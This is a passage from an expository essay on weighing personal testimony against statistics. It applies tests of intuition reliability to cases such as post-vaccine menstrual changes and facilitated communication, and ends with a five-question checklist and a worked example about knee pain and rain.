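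Kubin and colleagues measured respect rather than changes of opinion, and they found that sharing experience earned more respect than sharing facts only in moral disagreements. When people already agreed, or disagreed about something like blenders, facts earned as much respect as experience did.

Stories also stay in memory longer than statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs fades by 73 per cent within a day, and the effect of a story by only 32 per cent. In the main experiment, described in their 2023 overview of the research, 984 people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. Before guessing, they saw a summary of many reviews, one review with a description of what the reviewer had experienced, or nothing. The summary moved their beliefs by about 20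 percentage points and the single review by about 18. A day later, the summary's effect had fallen to about 5 points and the review's to about 12.

A person who weighs a story and a statistic fairly on Monday may lean towards the story by Tuesday without deciding to. Graeber and colleagues found that stories are memorable because their details make them distinct from other memories. Stories lose much of this advantage when people hear many similar ones, and statistics are easier to recall when they come with some context. The simplest protection is to write down one's conclusion while one still remembers the statistic.

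A story can change people's beliefs even when they know it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated what share of analysts thought well of an imaginary company. They saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a brief story that supported it. Some then learned that the information was about a different company, so it should have had no effect. The recommendation alone still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the recommendation with a story moved them by 4.2 points. The effect is small, but people were also more confident after the irrelevant stories. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

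Stories aren't always more persuasive than other kinds of evidence. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when a threat is severe, when the issue is health or when the decision affects oneself. Statistics are more persuasive in the opposite cases. An earlier analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), found that statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories have more influence on what people intend to do. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) compared films and television and radio dramas with messages that had the same content but no story. It found no significant difference across 14 comparisons, which may be too few to reveal a modest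 one.

The pattern Freling's team found is the opposite of what would help people. An earlier manuscript, *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), reports four experiments in which feeling vulnerable made people rely more on anecdotes. It gives the example of someone choosing between two medicines to prevent a disease, one backed by hearsay and the other by good trials. The choice matters little if the disease is hardly a threat, but if the threat is serious, one would expect people to pick the medicine backed by trials.

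Saini says in *UTA study* (Booth, 2020) that people make "more fact-based decisions when choosing for others" than for themselves. A story about a stranger's recovery is equally good evidence whether one is choosing for oneself or for a friend. So a patient who is about to refuse a treatment because of such a story could ask what she would advise a friend with the same illness to do. If she would advise the friend differently, she needs to find something about her own case that explains the difference.

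### Swapping the speaker

The same method works for arguments about politics. A reader can write down the rule they are relying on, then apply it to a speaker whose conclusion they dislike.

Suppose Maria supports stricter gun laws. She hears a survivor of a school shooting say that a ban on large magazines would have saved her classmates, because the gunman never had to reload. Maria finds this more convincing than any study and writes down the rule "People who have survived a school shooting know how to prevent the next one."

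Now she applies it to another survivor, who says that an armed guard would have ended the attack in seconds. Maria first objects that he has seen only one shooting, that he is still traumatised and that a gun-rights group pays for his speaking tour. The first two objections apply equally to the survivor she agrees with. The third might be a relevant difference, since money can affect what people say, but before using it she has to find out who pays for the first survivor's travel. Suppose a gun-control campaign does.

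Maria could accept both remedies, but she thinks armed guards would make schools more dangerous, so she has to change the rule. Her new rule is "Believe survivors about what happened in front of them, unless there is good evidence against it, and treat their remedies as ideas to test."

| Claim | Survivor who wants a magazine ban | Survivor who wants armed guards | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The gunman fired without reloading | Nobody armed came for six minutes | Believe both |
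| What it was like | She still can't sit with her back to a door | He still can't bear fire alarms | Believe both |
| What would have prevented deaths | Smaller magazines | An armed guard | Test both |

Under this rule, Maria can no longer use the first survivor's account to settle the question of magazines, though it was her favorite argument. She has also learned from a man she wanted to ignore that a six-minute wait is worth investigating, whatever one thinks of guards. To test the remedies fairly, she has to decide before she knows the results what kind of study she will accept. If a comparison of states with and without a magazine ban is good enough, a comparison of similar schools with and without guards should be good enough too.

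A rule can pass the swap and still be a bad one. Maria's first rule would have passed if she had been willing to accept every survivor's remedy. Alexander ends his essay with a gunfight in which the last philosopher left is Protagoras, who says that only he was consistent, because he had always let his own interest decide what was true.

People who prefer statistics can test themselves in the same way. Suppose a man's rule is to trust official figures over residents' complaints. In Flint, he would have sided with the officials who said the water was safe. If he thinks the residents were right, he needs a better rule, perhaps to trust official figures over complaints until someone produces better measurements. He then has to apply it even when he dislikes the people measuring. If a campaign group he dislikes spends six months counting thefts at the station and finds twice as many as the police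 did, he should check how the group counted before he quotes the police figure again.

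## Tests for telling sound intuitions from mistaken ones

Maria's exercise shows whether somebody applies a rule fairly, but people can apply a bad rule fairly. A good rule also has to pick out the intuitions that turn out to be right. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several tests for this, and we can compare them by applying each to cases where we know the answer.

### Seven tests

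The obvious test is how certain a person feels. René Descartes took as a general rule that whatever he perceived very clearly and distinctly was true. Certainty might be a good guide because people seem to have some idea of how reliable their information is. Most people are rightly surer of their mother's name than of the capital of Mongolia.

Haste or anger can also make people feel certain, so some philosophers ask whether an intuition survives reflection. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people should reflect carefully before accepting a moral principle as self-evident. In the twentieth century, John Rawls proposed relying on "considered judgements", which exclude those people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer.

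Sidgwick's tests of an intuition also include whether other people agree with it. If two people contradict each other about something each finds obvious, one of them must be mistaken, and neither can assume it is the other without a reason to trust their own judgment more.

Kahneman and Klein would ask whether the person has practised in an environment with reliable cues and good feedback. Moore (2016) turned their idea into a checklist for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. It covers how much experience you have, how complex and predictable the activity is, and how quickly and reliably you learn the results of your choices. Moore adds a question about time, since a driver who sees a child-sized blur in the road has to brake on intuition. Time pressure is a good reason to act on an intuition, but it doesn't make the intuition more likely to be right.

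When an intuition contradicts data, we can ask for a specific explanation of what went wrong with the data that someone else could check. "That figure averages over hours instead of callers" passes this test, but "statistics can prove anything" doesn't, because it identifies no particular error. Jeff Bezos similarly tells managers to examine a figure that doesn't fit the complaints.

Philosophers who write about "debunking" ask what caused an intuition. If the cause would have produced it whether or not it was true, the intuition is no evidence, and its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is about 1. Moore describes pilots in cloud who feel that the nose of the plane is pointing up when they are flying level, and who crash because they push it down. The inner ear produces that feeling in level flight, so pilots can't use it to judge whether the plane is climbing. Enoch and colleagues have a similar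 idea of a "sensitive" belief, which is one the person wouldn't hold if it were false.

Finally, a person can write down predictions before the outcomes are known, and someone can count how many come true. Paul Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas and Philip Tetlock's study of political experts both relied on such records.

These tests can be tried on eight cases. Six appeared earlier: the nurses, the basketball players, Amazon's customers, the typhoid doctor, Kahneman's officer candidates and the statin patients. The other two are women who said the Covid vaccine had changed their periods, and a method that seemed to let nonspeaking children communicate.

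### Periods after the Covid vaccine

By 2 September 2021, the UK's medicines regulator had received more than 30,000 reports of changed periods or unexpected bleeding after Covid vaccination, according to BMJ Group's *Link between menstrual changes after covid-19 vaccination is plausible*. Neither was listed as a common side effect. The vaccine trials couldn't show whether the vaccines caused these changes, because they hadn't recorded participants' cycles.

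The reports couldn't settle the question either. In her January 2022 editorial *Menstruation and covid-19 vaccination*, the immunologist Victoria Male points out that cycles vary naturally and that the regulator had no reports from unvaccinated women for comparison. In a Norwegian survey of 5,688 people, 37.8 per cent reported something unusual about their period even in cycles before vaccination. When a country vaccinates millions of women, many thousands will therefore notice a change soon afterwards even if the vaccine doesn't affect their periods.

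The comparison came from period-tracking apps. One American study used the records of 3,959 women, 2,403 of them vaccinated and the rest a control group. The review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* gives the results of a larger study of app users around the world, and *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* reports another. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines* (Dorjee, Sadoff and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 17 studies, including these.

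| Data | Extra days in the cycle, first dose | Extra days, second dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3,959 American app users | No effect | 0.45 |
| 19,622 app users worldwide | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Apple study, 9,652 people | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Combined studies | 0.34 | 0.62 |

By the second cycle after vaccination, the difference in the combined studies had disappeared. Payne, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk*, describe the small, temporary lengthening of the menstrual cycle in adult women as a consistent finding. The evidence on heavier bleeding is weaker. Norwegian women reported it almost twice as often after vaccination, but in the combined studies the increase was under 10 per cent and could have been due to chance.

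Nobody would notice half a day, so the women may have been noticing larger changes than the average. In the American study, 358 women had both doses within one cycle, and their next period came 2.3 days late on average. Among them, 10.6 per cent had a change of more than eight days, compared with 4.3 per cent of unvaccinated women. If about 4.3 per cent would have had such a change anyway, the vaccine caused the other 6.3 percentage points, or roughly 60 per cent of the large changes in that group.

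Most women were not in that group. Dorjee and colleagues found that a lengthened cycle was 19 per cent more likely after vaccination. Of every 119 vaccinated women who noticed one, about 100 would have had one anyway, so a woman who blamed the vaccine had about a one in six chance of being right about her own cycle. The women were right as a group that the vaccine could change periods, but most were probably wrong about the cause of the change they reported. Their reports also did not support the rumour that the vaccines cause infertility, which the evidence contradicts and which Male says drove much of the public concern.

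### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a method for people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities who speak few or no words. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while they point to letters on a keyboard. Children diagnosed with severe disabilities appeared to produce full sentences, and parents appeared to be having their first conversations with their children.

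Facilitated typing is easy to test, because a researcher can show the child something that the facilitator can't see. Wheeler and colleagues did this in 1993 with the 12 people who were best at facilitated typing in one autism programme. According to the abstracts collected by SUNY Cortland, when the typist and the facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the picture the facilitator had seen. The same year, Eberlin and colleagues kept facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions. None of the 21 participants showed any unexpected literacy, even after 20 hours of training.

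Defenders replied that formal tests make people anxious, and that some people with autism struggle to find an exact word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to meet these objections. They tested all 11 pupils who used the method in two Finnish schools. The pupils had used it for between one and three years, and their families and schools agreed that it worked. Staff considered six of the pupils to be of normal or superior intelligence because of what they had typed. A speech therapist whom the pupils already knew ran the test like an ordinary lesson, without screens, and accepted approximate answers.

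When the facilitators knew the answer, the pupils typed it correctly 81 times out of 100. When the facilitators didn't know it, the pupils typed something at least partly correct three times out of 190. In one task, the pupil saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit and the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". One pupil typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", and none of the pupils mentioned a rabbit. A boy who could write his own name with a pen typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. The therapist then secretly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two pupils turned it back over, and the rest kept typing on the blank side.

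The facilitators moved the pupils' hands without noticing, as people do with a Ouija board. Other facilitators have been surprised to learn that the words were their own. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review of the experiments, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control".

This case complicates the view that listeners can overcome their prejudice against disabled people by believing what they say. The parents and teachers thought they were doing that. Meanwhile, four of the 11 pupils sometimes resisted the method by force, or by spitting and kicking, which, at least, they were communicating themselves.

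Newer versions, in which the helper holds the letter board instead of the person's arm, are now popular in the United States. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (2026) reports that a federal autism panel has called on the government to pay for training in them. The two women who developed these methods have declined to put them through the kind of test that refuted the original. Elizabeth Bonker, a panel member who types on a keyboard held by her mother, says that calls for such tests are disrespectful. But the original method led to numerous false accusations of sexual abuse, so people named in typed messages have good reason to want to know who wrote them. The tests also protect anyone who really can type. A psychologist who works with these typists told KFF Health News that he had seen a handful out of a couple of hundred who could do it independently.

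### Trying the tests on all eight

In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of the intuition. For "Would differ if false", the test of origins, "yes" means that the person would probably have believed something else if the intuition had been wrong.

| Case | Felt certain | Survived reflection | Widely shared | Good feedback | Fault found in the data | Would differ if false | Predictions came true |
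|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hot hand (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not until 2018 | Partly | Yes |
| Amazon's callers (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Changed periods (right) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Typhoid doctor (wrong) | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | None offered | No | Yes |
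| Officer candidates (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | None offered | No | No |
| Statin symptoms (mostly wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Offered, but failed | No | No |
| Facilitated communication (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Offered, but failed | No | No |

Certainty and reflection are useless as tests because every intuition passes them. The Finnish teachers, for example, had years to reconsider theirs. Wide agreement is no better as a test.

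Good feedback separates the sound intuitions from the mistaken ones well. None of the people with mistaken intuitions had it, although the typhoid doctor and the facilitators had a lot of practice. Two of the sound intuitions only partly pass this test. A basketball player sees at once whether each shot goes in, but never how many streaks chance alone would produce. A woman who has had 200 periods knows what is normal for her, but can't observe what her next one would have been like without the vaccine.

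Asking people what is wrong with the data helps only if someone then checks their answer. The statin patients could say that they can't learn anything about their own bodies from an average, and the defenders of facilitated communication could say that tests cause anxiety. Both explanations were specific enough to check, and both failed. The basketball players were right, but for 33 years they had no explanation of what was wrong with the data. Whether people can offer an explanation is therefore only weak evidence of whether their intuition is right, until someone tests that explanation.

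All four mistaken intuitions fail the test of origins, because people would have formed them even if they were false. The facilitators would have seen sensible sentences whatever the child knew, since they were writing them. But the reports of changed periods mostly fail the test too, because women would have sent in thousands of them even if the vaccine had no effect. The hot hand is a mixed case, since people see streaks in random sequences, but there is some evidence that players can recognise a real one. Failing the test leaves an intuition unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The sensible response to the women's reports was to measure whether periods had changed, especially as nobody had good data against them.

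Checking whether people's predictions came true correctly sorts every case except the typhoid doctor, who had a perfect record because he was infecting his patients as he examined their tongues. Examining the origins of his intuition reveals the error, since his forecasts would have come true even if the tongue showed nothing. The track-record test's success in the other cases is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because researchers used similar records to decide whose intuitions were sound in the first place.

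### Why certainty and agreement go together

Work by Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, helps explain why a belief can be popular and confidently held but still wrong. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each and asked how sure they were of each choice. He deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13. The other 57 had no clear majority.

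Suppose a student got one question right and another wrong, and was surer of one answer than the other. Koriat's correlations imply that on questions the majority got right, the surer answer was correct about 74 per cent of the time. On questions the majority got wrong, the surer answer was correct only about 38 per cent of the time, so greater confidence was a sign of error. Where opinion was split, confidence hardly helped (52 per cent).

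Students were surest of the popular answer, whether or not it was true. Koriat argues that popularity and confidence both depend on how readily an answer comes to mind, and that students took this ease as a sign of being right. They reached popular answers faster and were more likely to choose them again when they saw the same question a second time. Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar results from various tasks.

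Discussion can make a group's judgment worse if the most confident person prevails. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) paired people without having them interact and took the answer of whichever was more confident. These answers were more accurate than those of the better member of the pair on questions where the majority was right, but the method backfired where the majority was wrong.

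On most subjects, though, the majority is right. Even with the misleading questions included, the more confident answer was correct about 62 per cent of the time. Certainty and agreement were also good guides when ordinary people predicted which psychology findings would replicate. Koriat (2012) notes that earlier studies found confidence to be a good guide to accuracy because they used tasks that participants mostly got right. The facilitators could not tell from their own certainty whether theirs was such a task, so they needed another test.

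### Objections to any test

We have to specify a kind of judgement before we can ask whether someone is reliable at it. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right kind the "generality problem". Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it in a 1998 paper as an objection to the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief that it is a maple can be classified as seeing, as seeing in good light, or as classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. Each of these types of process has its own success rate, and the theory has no rule for choosing which one determines whether her belief is justified.

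Suppose that 80 of a nurse's last 100 warnings about infection were correct, but only three of the ten that concerned extremely premature babies. A doctor deciding how far to trust her next warning about such a baby faces the same reference class problem, with intuitions instead of patients, and can use the same weighting formula. If her true success rate typically differs by about 10 percentage points between one kind of baby and the next, and chance shifts the rate in a group of ten by about 13 points, her 30 per cent rate for extremely premature babies gets a weight of roughly 0.38 and her overall 80 per cent rate gets the rest. The best estimate is then that her next warning has about a 61 per cent chance of being correct.

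Conee and Feldman could rightly reply that the formula only works once someone has decided to sort the warnings by prematurity rather than, say, the day of the week. A doctor has to make that choice on medical grounds, such as the fact that very premature babies show different signs of illness. Nobody has a formula for it, but the doctor can at least choose before looking at the results.

Another philosopher, Robert Cummins, argued in an essay the same year that intuitions need to be calibrated, as telescopes do. Before astronomers could trust what a new telescope showed them on the moon, they had to test it on things they could check in another way. Calibrating an intuition likewise requires independent access to the right answers, and Cummins argued that anyone who has such access doesn't need the intuition.

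This argument is too strong for the nurses. A blood test gives independent access only later, but a hospital can use past results to decide how seriously to take a new warning. The telescope was useful for the same reason, since people could check it on distant buildings before using it to look at the moon. Calibration on some cases can support trust in others if the new cases are similar enough. Cummins's objection is much stronger where nobody can check any case.

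The panel of eight cases is biased because researchers write about intuitions that are strikingly right or strikingly wrong, which leaves out ordinary hunches. The panel is also small. Even if 40 per cent of all mistaken intuitions came with good feedback, there would be a 13 per cent chance (0.6⁴) that none of the four in the panel did. It was also easier to fill in the table for people whose results we already knew.

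Half of the intuitions on the panel are sound, which makes any test look better than it would in everyday use. Suppose a test passes 80 per cent of sound intuitions and 20 per cent of mistaken ones. On the panel, 80 per cent of the intuitions that pass will be sound. But if only one in ten of the intuitions that contradict good data is sound, just 31 per cent of those that pass will be (0.08/0.26). Passing a decent test is therefore a reason to recheck the data, but often not enough reason to reject the data.

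### Where nobody can check the answer

No measurement shows whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. In ethics, nobody has a record of correct predictions or has practised with feedback on the right answers, so we can't use either to test an intuition. We can still ask how certain people are of it, whether it survives reflection, whether others share it and where it came from, but only the last of these tests was useful on the panel.

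The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that this is enough. He argues that people are justified in believing that things are as they seem unless they have a reason for doubt. He holds that demanding an independent check first would rule out far more than ethics, because nobody can check their senses without using their senses, or their memory without remembering something. Cummins fairly answers that touch can check sight and a diary can check memory, but it is hard to name anything outside moral intuition that could check it.

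But in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer argues that evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest produce many moral intuitions, and would have done so whether or not the intuitions were true. He puts more trust in formal principles, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Another is that two cases alike in every other respect must also be morally alike. It is hard to see why evolution or a particular culture would lead people to believe these principles if they were false.

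An example from the philosopher Peter Singer illustrates the approach. Most people think it would be monstrous to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save a pair of expensive shoes, but acceptable to buy the shoes instead of giving the money to a charity that would save a child abroad. The formal principle requires a morally relevant difference between the cases, and the obvious difference is distance. But our ancestors could help only people nearby, so they would probably have evolved weaker feelings about distant strangers even if distance didn't matter. The feeling that distance matters is therefore poor evidence that it does.

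That argument weakens one intuition without showing that distance is irrelevant. Someone might still defend a difference on other grounds, perhaps that thousands of other people could also give to the charity. Formal principles can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief to give up. The test of origins may also cast doubt on too many moral intuitions. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that evolution influenced human values very widely, and on that view even the horror at the drowning child is suspect. Huemer's method can rank moral intuitions from more to less suspect, but people who disagree about the ranking have no measurement to settle it.

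### Five questions, in order

Where measurement is possible, the tests that did best on the panel suggest the following questions. They start with the cheapest.

1. What exactly does the person claim? If it is only what happened to them or how it felt, believe them unless there is good evidence against it. The other questions are for claims about rates, causes and remedies.
2. Would the person probably believe it even if it were false?
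3. Has the person practised this kind of judgement, with feedback that would have revealed their mistakes?
4. If data contradict the person, what do they think went wrong with the data, and what happened when someone checked?
5. Do the person's predictions come true when they write them down in advance and can't influence the result?

Suppose Joan says that her knee aches the evening before it rains. Her doctor knows of a large study that found no link, on average, between weather and joint pain. Joan is the authority on whether her knee aches, but her claim that the aches come before rain is about a rate, so the doctor goes on to the other questions.

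Joan might well believe this even if it were false. If it rains on half the days where she lives, rain will follow about half of her aches by chance, and she is more likely to remember those. She may also hear the forecast and start to notice her knee. Her feedback is quick but incomplete, because she checks the sky after an ache but never counts the rainy days that followed a painless evening. She can explain how the study might be wrong about her, since an average can hide a few people who are sensitive to the weather, and she can check whether she is one of them.

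A woman who thinks her knee aches before rain writes down each evening, for 60 evenings, whether it aches, before she sees a forecast. It aches on 20 evenings, and rain follows 14 of them (70 per cent). Rain also follows 16 of the 40 evenings without an ache (40 per cent). Unlike the typhoid doctor, she can't cause what she predicts. If her knee had no connection with the rain, chance would produce a gap at least this large in her favour about 3 per cent of the time.

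The doctor still has to weigh Joan's results against the study. They are at most about 12 times as likely if her knee predicts rain as if it doesn't. If the doctor thinks one patient in ten is sensitive in this way, the odds that Joan is sensitive go from 1:9 to at most about 12:9, a 57 per cent chance. Another 60 evenings would probably settle the question. Until then, Joan loses nothing by taking an umbrella when her knee aches, but she would be unwise to move somewhere drier because of it.
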